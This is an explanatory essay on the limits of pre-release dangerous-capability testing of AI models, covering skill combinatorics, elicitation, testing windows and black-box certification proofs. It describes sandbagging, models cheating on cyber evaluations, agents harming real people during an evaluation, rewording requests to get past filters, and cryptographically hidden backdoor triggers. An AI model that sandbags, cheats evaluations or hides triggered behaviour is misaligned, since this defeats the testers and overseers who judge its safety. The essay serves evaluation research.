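# The combinatorial argument against exhaustive capability testing before an AI model's release

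## What testing before release can establish

Before a company releases a new AI model, its staff and a few outside organizations test whether the model could help someone do serious harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. A current model has thousands of skills, a single request can draw on several of them, and the possible combinations far outnumber the tests anyone could run. According to the combinatorial argument, exhaustive testing for dangerous capabilities is therefore impossible. How much this matters depends on what the testers want to show, since some conclusions need far more testing than others.

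### Skills, combinations and tests

A skill here is an ability that a tester can name and test separately, such as translating a text or finding an error in code. A k-way combination is a set of k different skills that one task requires together. Suppose a museum conservator gives a model a German handbook on cleaning bronze and asks for a week's work plan for one statue. This task requires a 3-way combination, because the model has to translate the handbook, know enough chemistry to tell which cleaning agent suits the metal, and plan the days around drying times. A model could pass separate tests of translation, chemistry and planning and still write a plan that would damage the statue, because it lost track of a warning in the handbook before drawing up the schedule. A tester who has only the three separate results has to infer how well the model would do the combined task.

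Exhaustive testing means testing every combination in a stated set, so the tester does not have to infer anything about the set. Three skills give seven combinations (each skill alone, the three pairs and the triple), which can be tested in an afternoon.

A hazardous combination is a k-way combination that enables serious harm although each skill in it is harmless alone. The statue example does not meet this definition. Whether a combination does depends a lot on how narrowly the skills are defined. "Chemistry" covers both metal polish and toxic gases, so a tester who wants to distinguish them needs a longer list of narrower skills.

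A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when testers help it do its best. This help, called elicitation, consists of prompts, tools, extra training and computing time. For the statue, it might mean a better-worded request, a reference work on alloys, and time for the model to check its own plan. Every trial uses up part of the testing budget, which is the number of tests that the available money, time and expert labour allow. The statue trials require expert labour because somebody who knows bronze has to mark the answers.

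### What a model can do and what it does

Suppose the model declines the conservator's request because the name of a solvent triggers a safety filter. The tester records a failure, but the model may still be able to write the plan, and someone who rewords the request to get past the filter might get it. The refusal therefore doesn't establish that the model lacks the capability.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that testing only the commercial version of a model is unreliable because its guardrails can hide how capable it is. For example, Anthropic's two strongest public offerings are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone,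 while Mythos has looser ones and approved organisations can apply for it. A tester who saw only Fable could mistake its safeguards for a lack of ability.

Testers ask for "helpful-only" versions, which lack the training that makes a model refuse. The choice of version can change what a test measures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a test of how well a model can plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign, using a helpful-only variant with reduced safety training. In that test, the variant was more capable than the earlier Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. With an ordinary version, refusals could have made the comparison less clear.

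A model can also do badly on purpose, which testers call sandbagging and which is harder to spot than a refusal. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute found that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but it had no evidence at the time that they tried to do so unprompted. Sandbagging is harder to rule out when a model notices that it is being tested.

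### Three things a tester might claim

When testing ends, the testers might state one of three conclusions, which differ greatly in strength. The strongest is that no hazardous combination exists, meaning that the model cannot combine any set of individually harmless skills into something seriously harmful. A weaker conclusion is that the share of combinations that are hazardous is below some limit, say one in 100,000. The third is only that the model cannot do the dangerous tasks on a named list. For a museum, the corresponding assurances would be that the model never spoils an object, that it spoils fewer than one in 100,000, and that it can safely handle the five bronzes in the lobby.

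If no hazardous combination exists, the hazardous share is zero and no list will contain one. But a small share, or a list on which testing finds none, does not show that none exists. In a set of a million combinations, a share below one in 100,000 still allows up to nine hazardous ones, which may include the worst. A clean result on a list also gives no information about tasks that its compilers never thought of.

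Developers' safety policies mostly focus on lists of specific dangerous capabilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, records that twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025. Every policy in METR's original 2024 survey used capability thresholds, which are named abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, that call for stronger protection. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes the same practice. Developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risk without safeguards, then design tests for them. In one design, novices simulate a core sequence of steps in a biological attack, some with the model and some without, and testers measure how much more often those with the model succeed.

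In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model had reached the CB-1 threshold, meaning that it could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of CB-2, the threshold at which it would replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. These are careful judgments about two named thresholds, but they have no bearing on hazardous combinations that nobody has categorized.

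### Why a failure counts for less than a success

The CB-2 judgement depends partly on what the model did badly. Three weeks later Anthropic reached the same verdict on Opus 5.5, noting that it had not overcome several weaknesses that had disqualified Mythos 5.1. The field has long used this kind of evidence. Lawrence Chan, then at METR, pointed out in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that developers were implicitly relying on low test scores to argue that their models were safe, on the reasoning that a model that fails a biology quiz can hardly help build a bioweapon.

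A success in testing establishes more than a failure does. If a model produces a sound plan for the statue once, then it can produce one, even if later attempts fail. If it fails, the tester has learned only that it failed with this prompt, these tools, this much computing time and this many attempts, and a different prompt might have worked.

One success is enough to show that a model has a capability, provided the tester has ruled out cheating. A model that finds the answer key in a badly secured folder has shown some skill, but not the one being tested. This is a current problem, and the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* include a July 2026 finding of cheating in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations.

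Failed attempts never prove that a model can't do a task, partly because a model that succeeds only rarely can fail many times in a row. If a model succeeds at a task once in a hundred attempts, on average, the chance that a hundred independent attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. More than a third of testers who ran that experiment would see only failures, while an attacker who made a thousand attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

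Computing time matters as much as the number of attempts. *More compute, more capability*, a study by the AI Security Institute, measured how models' scores changed as they were allowed more tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) for each task. Models solved about 8% of the tasks in the institute's cybersecurity suite only with 10 million tokens or more, and some of those tasks took as many as 50 million. No model completed a simulated network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours until it had at least 30 million. The strongest models succeeded 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours when allowed 2.5 million tokens, and on tasks that take about 14 hours when allowed 50 million, so testing them only at the lower limit would have greatly understated their ability.

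The institute found that tasks that would take a skilled person longer also need more tokens, so a fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. Tasks that combine several skills will usually be longer than tasks that need only one, so a tight cap probably hides combined abilities more than single ones, although the institute did not test this.

Failures can still be evidence that a model lacks a capability. On a health benchmark in the same study, every model's score levelled off within its usual computing allowance, and more computing did not raise it. A failure is better evidence of inability when the score has levelled off than when it is still rising, because a rising score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. The institute is now trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model's measured capability has stopped growing. A tester who has also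 varied the prompts, supplied the tools and removed the refusals can make a reasonable case that a model cannot do a particular task. This takes a lot of work per task, but it is manageable for a short list.

### Release testing in late 2026

Developers test their own models and publish the results in system cards, long documents that accompany a release. Government institutes test some of the same models. The UK's AI Security Institute belongs to a network with members in nine countries and the European Union, according to the institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Its American counterpart is in the Commerce Department and was until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. HPCwire reported in May 2026 that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give the American centre their most capable models before release,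 including variants with reduced or removed guardrails. Private evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio also test models, each with its own speciality.

Most of this testing depends on the companies' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the UK institute has no legal power to compel a company to share a model, and they describe its early access as under threat. The American testing framework is also voluntary. The White House finalised it in August but had not made it public when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Chan, who has since left METR, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on the companies' "good side", and he attributed the short testing windows and limited access to that dependence.

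The publicly documented windows for testing before release are short. The blogger miclchen compiled them in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, using an AI model to gather the cases and spot-checking the results. Many releases have no published figure, so the documented windows may not be typical.

| Model | Outside tester | Testing time before release |
|---|---|---|
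| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the appropriate evaluation period for most systemic risks and evaluation methods is at least 20 business days. No evaluation in the table lasted that long. Apollo Research also had early access to Opus 4.6 but declined to give a formal assessment because designing the necessary experiments would have taken too long.

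In July 2026 Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported testers' complaints that they get days of access where they once had weeks, and that they share a single, capped connection to the model and hit the limit before they can run a large evaluation. Good test material has also become expensive. One company, asked for a harder cybersecurity test built on serious, unpublished software flaws, found that each flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000 on a market where competing buyers include the Russian and North Korean governments. The easier tests no longer distinguish more capable models from less capable ones. David Slater, whose company Armadin attacks clients' systems to find their weaknesses, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that testers were measuring only the "most bare bones fundamentals" of capability.

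The tests have themselves become dangerous. During a cyber evaluation at the UK's AI Security Institute, AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people. The institute stopped its highest-risk cyber evaluations and could resume most testing only after tightening its security, as it explained in a blog post of 1 October, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Later that month, the institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) stated that capabilities had advanced faster than several risk management practices, and that risks now arise earlier, while a model is still in development. The institute proposed to work with industry on technical standards and said it did not want to impose requirements.

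Mai, Channing and Choshen cite a project that ran 21,730 trials across nine models and nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or under $2 a trial. Long trials can cost far more. At Fable 5.2's list price of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, one attempt that uses 50 million tokens costs between $400 and $2,000 before discounts. The institute's study of token needs used 78 cyber tasks. Ten attempts of that length at each task would use 39 billion tokens and cost between $312,000 and about $1.6 million to test one model in one field.

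Better statistics can let testers cover more tasks with the same number of runs. The institute's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool for stopping repeated runs of a task once the estimated success rate is precise enough. In trials on public benchmarks, this saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs. When the estimated success rate falls below 1%, however, the tool requires more data, because the test may be meant to find a single rare success.

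## The argument that combinations outnumber any possible set of tests

The most ambitious thing a tester could claim about a model is that it has no hazardous combination of skills at all. According to the combinatorial argument, testing can never support this claim, because there are too many combinations to test. A careful version has five premises:

1. A model has N separate skills, and N is at least several hundred.
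2. One task can require any k of these skills together, and the number of possible sets grows roughly as the k-th power of N.
3. Every test costs money and time, and every testing budget is finite.
4. Models can succeed at combinations that they never met in training, and their scores on the separate skills don't show which ones.
5. Skills that are harmless alone can enable serious harm together.

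Once tasks require enough skills, there are too many combinations of skills for testers to test them all. The model may succeed at some of the untested combinations, and any of these might be hazardous. Testing therefore cannot rule out the existence of a hazardous combination.

### Counting the combinations

Suppose a tester has a list of 1,000 skills and picks two of them, one after the other. There are 1,000 options for the first pick and 999 for the next, which makes 999,000 ways to pick. This counts every pair twice, since translation and chemistry are the same pair as chemistry and translation, so the number of pairs is 999,000 / 2 = 499,500. Three skills can come up in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 different orders, so the number of triples is 1,000 × 999 × 998 / 6 = 166,167,000. The general formula is the binomial coefficient:

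C(N, k) = N × (N − 1) × … × (N − k + 1) / (k × (k − 1) × … × 1)

For 1,000 skills it gives about 4.14 × 10^10 sets of four and 8.25 × 10^12 sets of five.

The figure of 1,000 skills is an illustration, which *SKILL-MIX* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) uses for the same calculation. Nobody knows how many skills a model has, and the answer depends on how finely one divides them. In *Toward Skill-Native LLMs*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model label thousands of test questions, merged near-duplicates and got 558 skills. *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models* uses another automatic method to find hundreds of skills in 46,000 questions from 12 benchmarks. Halving the list to 500 skills cuts the number of five-skill combinations by a factor of about 32 but still leaves 255 billion.

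Tasks that need five or six skills are fairly common. In an example by He and colleagues, a model planning a conference trip has to find the cheapest suitable flight and hotel in a table, work out the remaining budget, draw up an itinerary, keep track of the booking, revise the plan when a session moves, and write to the manager about it. This task combines six skills, and a list of 1,000 skills has about 1.37 × 10^15 possible combinations of six.

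### What testing them all would cost

The table shows the cost of running one test for each combination of 1,000 skills. It assumes that a short question-and-answer test costs ten cents and that a long agent task, in which the model works through many steps with tools, costs $100. The last column assumes that each test takes a minute and that 1,000 run at once.

| Skills per task (k) | Combinations | Cost at 10 cents a test | Cost at $100 a test | Time for one-minute tests |
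|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 499,500 | $49,950 | $50 million | 8 hours |
| 3 | 166 million | $16.6 million | $16.6 billion | 115 days |
| 4 | 41.4 billion | $4.14 billion | $4.14 trillion | 79 years |
| 5 | 8.25 trillion | $825 billion | $825 trillion | 15,700 years |

A large AI company could pay about $17 million to test every combination of three with short questions, but the tests would take 115 days, and outside testers usually get only a few days or weeks. Nobody could pay the $825 billion needed to test every combination of five, and finishing within a week would require running more than 800 million tests at once. If each test were a $100 agent task, testing just the pairs would cost about $50 million.

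The claim that combinations exceed "any budget" is true only above some k, which depends on what a test costs. With $1 billion, testers could cover every triple at ten cents a test, but only the pairs at $100. Cheaper tests extend coverage slowly because there are about 250 times as many combinations of four skills as of three, and about 200 times as many of five as of four. The price of a test would have to fall by those factors for the same budget to cover combinations with one more skill.

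These figures are low in some respects, because they allow only one attempt per combination. If a model succeeds at a task once in a hundred attempts on average, a tester needs 299 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Testing every triple that many times, at ten cents an attempt, would cost about $5 billion. The order of skills can also matter. He et al. found that moving from one skill to another can be harder than moving in the opposite direction, and five skills can be arranged in 120 orders.

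Expert labour may limit testing before money does. *Limitations*, part of an AI safety textbook by the French research centre CeSIA, cites an evaluation in which a human comparison group spent more than 568 hours on seven tasks, or about 81 hours on each. At that rate, human comparisons for every pair drawn from 1,000 skills would take about 40 million hours, or roughly 20,000 working years.

He and colleagues ran into this problem at k = 2. They wanted to know how much accuracy a model loses when it switches from any one of their 558 skills to any other, but testing all of the roughly 310,000 ordered pairs was infeasible on their budget. Instead, they grouped the skills into nine domains, such as mathematics and planning, and measured switches between each skill and each domain. This took about 5,000 evaluations in each direction, and they used the results to estimate the loss for each pair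 of skills. At five prompts per evaluation, testing every pair directly would have taken about 1.6 million prompts and cost about $156,000 at ten cents each. A frontier developer could afford that, although this group of mostly academic researchers could not.

### Why untested combinations matter

Training data contain only a small part of the possible combinations. Yu and colleagues estimated that RedPajama, a large public collection of training text, has fewer than 50 billion sentences. If each sentence showed a different set of five skills out of 1,000, the collection would still cover only 0.6% of the sets. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, infer that a model must generalise to handle combinations it has not seen. If models could not do this, the number of combinations would be less worrying, because a developer could search the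 training data for dangerous ones and ignore the rest.

Skill-Mix was an early attempt to measure whether models can combine skills. Yu and colleagues collected 101 language skills, such as metaphor, the red herring and simple logical inference, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and beekeeping. For each test, they drew k skills and one topic at random and asked a model to write about the topic in at most k − 1 sentences, showing every skill. For k = 5, there are about 79 million sets of skills, or 7.9 billion possible requests once the topics are included. The researchers tried 100 of these. They also took a four-skill version of the test themselves and averaged over seven minutes per answer.

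GPT-4, the strongest model the researchers tested, wrote three answers to each request, and only the best one counted. GPT-4 also graded the answers, and under its grading it got full marks on 36% of requests at k = 5 and 29% at k = 6. When the researchers withheld credit for skills that the text mentioned by name, the rates fell to 24% and 19%. When they also left out the 17 most common skills, the rates fell to 12% and 8%. Most of the other models were already failing at k = 3.

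To find out whether GPT-4 was only repeating combinations from its training data, Yu and colleagues estimated how often each skill and topic occurs in ordinary text. After they removed the common skills, a short passage from RedPajama showed a given skill at most 1.44% of the time on average and dealt with a given topic at most 0.22% of the time. If skills and topics occur independently, the probability that a passage combines five given skills with a given topic is at most 0.0144^5 × 0.0022, or about 1.4 × 10^-12. The expected number of such passages in 50 billion sentences is then at most about 0.07, so at most 7% of the possible requests had a precedent in the data. GPT-4 fully met 12%, so more than a third of its successes must have been new. With six skills (k = 6), at most 0.1% of requests had a precedent and GPT-4 fully met 8%, so nearly all of its successes were new.

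The result for k = 6 is much safer than the result for k = 5. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so RedPajama serves as a stand-in. If the real data had twice as many sentences, the guarantee for k = 5 would disappear, but at k = 6 it could have fifty times as many and over a third of the successes would still be new. The researchers checked the assumption of independence only for pairs of skills. The calculation also depends heavily on the topics. Without them, the same frequencies would allow each set of five skills to occur about 31 times in the data, so what was new at k = 5 may have been the use of those skills on that topic. This still matters to a tester, because knowledge of a topic is also a skill.

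Zhao and colleagues had better control over what their models had seen, because they did the extra training themselves. They trained Llama 2 13B, a small open model, on about 14,000 short texts by GPT-4. Some of these texts showed one skill each, and the others combined two or three literary or rhetorical skills. The researchers then tested combinations of other kinds of skill, such as reasoning and common-sense physics, which the training texts had shown only one at a time. Success at combining three of these skills rose from 4% to 37%, and at four from 1% to 9%, although no training text had combined more than three skills. Training on the single-skill texts alone raised success at three skills only to 5%. The model had apparently learned something about combining skills in general. This also makes testing harder, because a modest amount of extra training can improve a model's performance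 on many combinations at once, including those a tester has already marked as failures.

Later models do much better on this kind of work, although the best recent figures come from a different test. He et al., who share a senior author with Skill-Mix, built 300 tasks of two to ten steps. Each step depends on the previous answer and needs a skill from a different domain than the step before. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74.8%, GPT-5.5 72.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 70.0%. These are average scores per step, so they aren't comparable with the full-mark rates in Skill-Mix, where an answer missing one skill doesn't count. If errors were independent, a model that got each step right 75% of the time would complete only about 6% of ten-step tasks without an error.

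The same study compared each model's accuracy on separate skills with its accuracy on the same skills within a longer task. Across five domains, Opus 4.7 fell from 75.0% to 70.7%, GPT-5.5 from 72.8% to 68.2%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 81.7% to 76.3%. The small open model Qwen3-4B fell much further, from 28.4% to 15.8%. A common error was to keep using the previous step's skill, for instance by giving a short number when the next step called for a story.

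Strong models therefore keep most of their ability when they combine skills, but separate tests don't show exactly where they will lose it. He and colleagues found that models had more trouble switching into or out of science than any other domain, even though science questions were among the easier ones for them.

### Who makes the argument

Sources mention the argument more often than they develop it. CeSIA's textbook has a paragraph on the "combinatorial explosion of interaction scenarios", which concerns interacting parts of AI systems more than skills within one model. In its example, one model can plan, another has access to information, and both operate in a system that lets them use outside tools. Together they create risks that no part has alone, much as harmless chemicals can form a dangerous compound. CeSIA concludes that comprehensive testing is "fundamentally intractable" and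 asks how anyone could be confident after exploring 0.001% of the possibilities.

CeSIA gives no derivation, and its one estimate of size, "millions of potential interaction patterns", is too small to support the textbook's conclusion. Five million tests would cost $500,000 at ten cents each and $500 million at $100 each. Most testers couldn't afford the larger sum, but it is hardly a fundamental barrier. The conclusion holds only if tests are expensive or if combinations of four or five parts are counted, which are far more numerous.

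Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, they argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on what a model can do but never upper bounds, because a failure may only reflect poor elicitation and testers have no principled way to tell whether it does.

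Their main example is a test of whether GPT-4 Turbo could exploit buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write data outside the memory a program has set aside for it. The model initially exploited only 5% of them. When a project called Naptime gave it better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

This argument would apply even to a model with only three skills, because it doesn't depend on counting combinations. But it also worsens the problem that the counting argument describes. If a tester can never be sure that one failure is final, the costs in the table cover only a single quick look at each combination, and a thorough attempt at each would cost far more.

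Barnett and Thiergart do discuss combined skills at one point. They say a model may be partly competent at several components of a dangerous task and pick up the missing ones from material in the prompt, and that testers can hardly predict when this will work. CeSIA gives a harmless example of a model learning from its prompt. Researchers at Google DeepMind gave a Gemini model a grammar book and a dictionary of Kalamang, a language with very few speakers that was probably absent from its training data, and the model could then translate to or from it. A user can add a skill after the testers have drawn up their list, so N is not fixed either.

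Barnett and Thiergart are less categorical about human misuse, which they think testers could in principle assess, provided those testers are better than any attacker at finding and exploiting dangerous capabilities. They think current evaluations fall far short of this standard. They also expect testers to overlook whole categories of risk. For example, a model trained on genetic data as well as text might notice biological threats that no human has thought of.

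Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) argue in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that evaluations can't give total confidence in a model's safety, because nobody can anticipate every harmful scenario or every capability that might enable one. They quote the UK institute as saying that evaluations cannot currently certify that a system is safe. They also report a more optimistic view from the researcher Luca Righetti, who thinks that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe with respect to that particular risk. Righetti's view is compatible with the combinatorial argument, because it covers only risks for which someone has written a test.

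A separate theorem about black-box testing supports a related conclusion without any list of skills.

### The hidden premises

The table counts one test for each combination. But a task that requires ten skills contains 45 pairs and 120 triples of skills, and a model that completes it has handled all of them together at least once. If one test can cover many combinations in this way, testing every pair or triple takes far fewer runs than the number in the table. A failure is less useful, because it doesn't show which skills interfered with each other.

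The argument also assumes that every combination is a possible hazard. The skill list of He and colleagues includes the movement of the knight in Chinese chess and the legal doctrine of merger. These two are hard to imagine enabling serious harm together, and a tester with a limited budget would sensibly skip them. The total count matters only if testers can't reliably rule out such combinations in advance. Suppose they could show that every hazard draws only on 200 of the 1,000 skills. Those 200 form about 1.3 million triples, which would cost $131,000 to test at ten cents each, and 2.5 billion groups of five, which would cost about $254 million. The latter is about 3,000 times less than the $825 billion for groups of five from all 1,000 skills. But showing that the other 800 skills are irrelevant is difficult, and Barnett and Thiergart would doubt that anyone can do it.

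Finally, the argument requires that testers can infer little or nothing about one combination from the result for another. If they could infer a great deal, they would need to test only a few thousand combinations. Taken literally, this premise is false. Zhao and colleagues trained models on combinations of literary skills, and the models got better at combinations of reasoning skills, so performance on different combinations must have something in common. The shortcut that He and colleagues took also assumes a regular pattern, in which the difficulty of leaving one skill is multiplied by the difficulty of taking up another.

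A weaker version of the premise is more plausible: results on some combinations predict results on others, but with errors. A tester can tolerate some wrong predictions when estimating how many combinations are hazardous, if the error rate is known, but to claim that none are hazardous, the tester would need to be right about all 8.25 trillion combinations of five.

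## A proof that black-box tests cannot certify every case

In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (2026), Wu, Sima and Szpankowski prove that no black-box testing procedure can give an exact all-clear for every model, even among fairly simple models, unless it tests a large share of all the tasks. In black-box testing, the tester sees a model's inputs and outputs but not its internal workings. The proof does not rule out an all-clear from fewer tests when the tester already knows something about how the model behaves.

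### Task families, capabilities and protocols

A task family is the set of all tasks that a claim about a model covers. For the claim that a model can add, the family contains every pair of whole numbers. Wu and colleagues use "capability" to mean a summary of the model's behaviour across the family, such as its error rate on each task or on the worst one. An evaluation protocol is the tester's procedure for choosing queries and turning the answers into an estimate.

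The tester in this framework has some advantages over a real one. The tester knows the whole task family in advance, can choose each query based on earlier answers, and can ask about things outside the family. But the tester cannot look inside the model or retrain it, which rules out the extra training that real testers sometimes use to elicit capabilities. A protocol succeeds if its estimate is probably close to the truth for every model in a stated class. The negative results depend heavily on the requirement that this hold for every model.

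### Unrelated environments

An environment is a source of test questions, such as one hospital's patient notes or one country's tax forms. According to Proposition 3.1 of the paper, some sets of m environments require on the order of m/ε² tests to estimate a model's error rate in each environment to within ε.

In the proof, each environment contains a single question, which the model gets wrong with probability either 1/2 + 2ε or 1/2 − 2ε. A separate coin toss for each environment decides which. An estimate accurate to within ε has to reveal which rate applies. Telling the two rates apart takes on the order of 1/ε² attempts, and attempts in one environment give no information about the others. If a tester divides n tests among m environments, at least one environment gets n/m or fewer on average, so n has to be on the order of m/ε². Testing each environment separately takes only slightly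 more tests, so no cleverer method could save much.

If each k-way combination counts as one environment, m is the number of combinations. A list of 1,000 skills has about 166 million triples, so with a margin of five percentage points, m/ε² is about 66 billion. At ten cents a test, that many tests would cost nearly $7 billion, compared with $16.6 million for testing each triple once. The proposition leaves out a constant factor, so these figures are rough.

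Wu and colleagues add that finding just the worst error rate requires no less testing. The random coins don't quite show this, because among many environments at least one is almost certain to have the higher rate, so a tester could guess the maximum without testing anything. But if the model has the lower rate everywhere except perhaps in one environment, the tester has to check them all, which takes about the same total amount of testing.

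Testers of dangerous capabilities can often use fewer attempts per combination if they only need to catch a success rather than estimate how often it happens. Catching a one-in-a-hundred success takes 299 attempts, while estimating a success rate near 50% to within one percentage point takes roughly 10,000. Either number must still be multiplied by m. That factor shrinks only if the environments are related, and the same paper proves that far fewer tests can be enough when environments overlap.

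### A hidden block of failures

Theorem 3.10 concerns claims about every case. Suppose each task is a string of n binary digits, so there are 2^n tasks, and the model either passes or fails each one. The tester wants to count the failures with an error of at most M. The same mathematics applies to testing for dangerous capabilities, where a "failure" would be a task on which the model gives serious help with harm.

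The proof compares a model that never fails with one that fails on a block of 2M + 1 consecutive tasks, at a random position, and succeeds on all others. The tester may run T queries.

1. Until a query lands in the block, both models give identical answers. Choosing queries in light of earlier answers doesn't help, because every answer so far has been "no failure".
2. Each query has a chance of about (2M + 1)/2^n of landing in the block. The chance that any of the T queries does so is at most about T(2M + 1)/2^n.
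3. If T(2M + 1) ≤ 2^(n−2), this chance is at most a quarter. At least three times in four, the tester would see a clean record from either model.
4. The tester then has to name a number. If it is M or less, it is too low by more than M for the model with the block. If it is greater than M, it is too high by more than M for the perfect model. When the two models are equally likely, the tester is wrong at least half the time.
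5. Overall, the tester is wrong with a probability of at least 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, and so can't be right two times in three.

Picking queries at random doesn't help either, because a randomised procedure is a mixture of fixed procedures, each of which does at least this badly on average.

The flawed model can be small. Wu and colleagues prove the theorem for Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit can create the block with two comparisons, which check that the task's number is at least the block's first number and at most its last. The number of gates this takes grows only in proportion to n, so a tester could run far more queries than the circuit has gates and still miss the flaw.

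With n = 40 there are about 1.1 trillion tasks. A billion queries can miss a block of 273 failures, so the tester can't reliably count failures to within 136. With a million queries, the margin is more than 137,000. Even with a hundred billion queries, or 9% of all tasks, the tester can't reliably distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails exactly once. The chance of finding a single randomly placed failure equals the share of tasks tested, so a 95% chance requires testing 95% of them.

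The argument works for any numbered list, including the 8.25 trillion combinations of five skills. Even if one test could show whether a combination is hazardous, a billion tests, costing $100 million at ten cents each, wouldn't let testers count the hazardous combinations to within 1,030.

The missed block in the first example makes up only about one in four billion tasks. The theorem therefore makes it very difficult to claim that no hazardous combination exists, but it barely affects the claim that such combinations are rare.

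### When known structure helps

Theorem 3.10 rules out a testing procedure that works for every model in the class, but it doesn't imply that testing must fail for any particular model. A tester usually has just one model to judge, and if the tester knows it belongs to a narrower class, a few tests may be enough.

Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions. Suppose there are 40 switches, and any number of them, or none, may be connected to a lamp. The lamp lights when an odd number of the connected switches are on, and a lit lamp represents a failure. If no switch is connected, the lamp never lights. If at least one is connected, flipping a connected switch always changes the lamp, so the lamp is lit in exactly half of the 1.1 trillion settings. The chance that 20 random settings would all leave such a lamp dark is less than one in a million. A tester could also turn on each switch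 alone, which takes 40 tests and reveals what the lamp does in every setting.

Testing is easy here because if a parity function fails at all, it fails often. It isn't easy because the class is small, since there are as many parity functions as there are settings of the switches. But the tester has to know in advance that the lamp follows a parity function, because a lamp that lights up only in a hidden block of 273 settings would also be expected to give twenty dark results.

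### Hidden failures in trained models

The theorem would describe a trained model well if the model failed on a small set of tasks, its other answers gave no hint of this, and the tester could not guess where those tasks were. Wu and colleagues expect similar results to hold for neural networks but have not proved them. A neural network can make two comparisons, so networks with such a flaw exist, but this does not show whether ordinary training produces them.

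*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) analyses models that behave safely until a trigger appears in the input. People can plant such a flaw on purpose. Suppose the trigger appears in one in 10,000 test prompts but in half of all real use. A tester who runs 1,000 random tests has a 90% chance of never seeing it. If the model is always harmful with the trigger and harmless without it, its rate of harm in real use is 50%, while the rate for a model without the flaw is zero. Srivastava's bound implies that any estimate based on these tests will be off by at least 11 percentage points on average for one of the two models.

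Cryptography can make the trigger almost impossible to find. In another of Srivastava's constructions, the model misbehaves when two numbers in the prompt match under a secret function that is infeasible to reverse. Somebody with the key can produce matching numbers, but a tester who has neither the key nor the function has practically no chance of finding a pair. The result relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions. Srivastava also cautions that these are worst-case models and the bounds don't imply that typical trained models behave this way.

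A planted trigger is more dangerous than a block in a truly random place because someone has the key and knows where the trigger is. An attacker without a key is no better off than the tester, and even with a billion queries will also miss a randomly placed block three times in four.

Ordinary training has also left surprising failures in very strong systems. KataGo, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, was far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it, using less than 14% of KataGo's training compute. The second program won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it was otherwise weak enough to lose to amateurs. It lured KataGo into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones, a trick that human experts could learn to copy.

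KataGo's ordinary training games had not fixed this weakness, just as a tester's queries can miss the block in the theorem. But Wang and colleagues found it without reading KataGo's weights, the numbers a network learns in training. They could feed positions to its network and see the output, and they pitted their program first against weaker, earlier versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it improved. A search for the theorem's hidden block has no such partial successes to build on. A deliberate search can therefore do much better against a trained model than one would expect from the theorem, if partial successes can guide it to the model's weaknesses.

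The weakness was hard to remove even after it was found. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes attacks on later versions of KataGo that had trained against the trick. A retrained adversary won 65% of its games against one of them. The developer then added more of the losing positions to the training data, but another adversary won 56% of its games against the next version, even when KataGo searched much more before each move.

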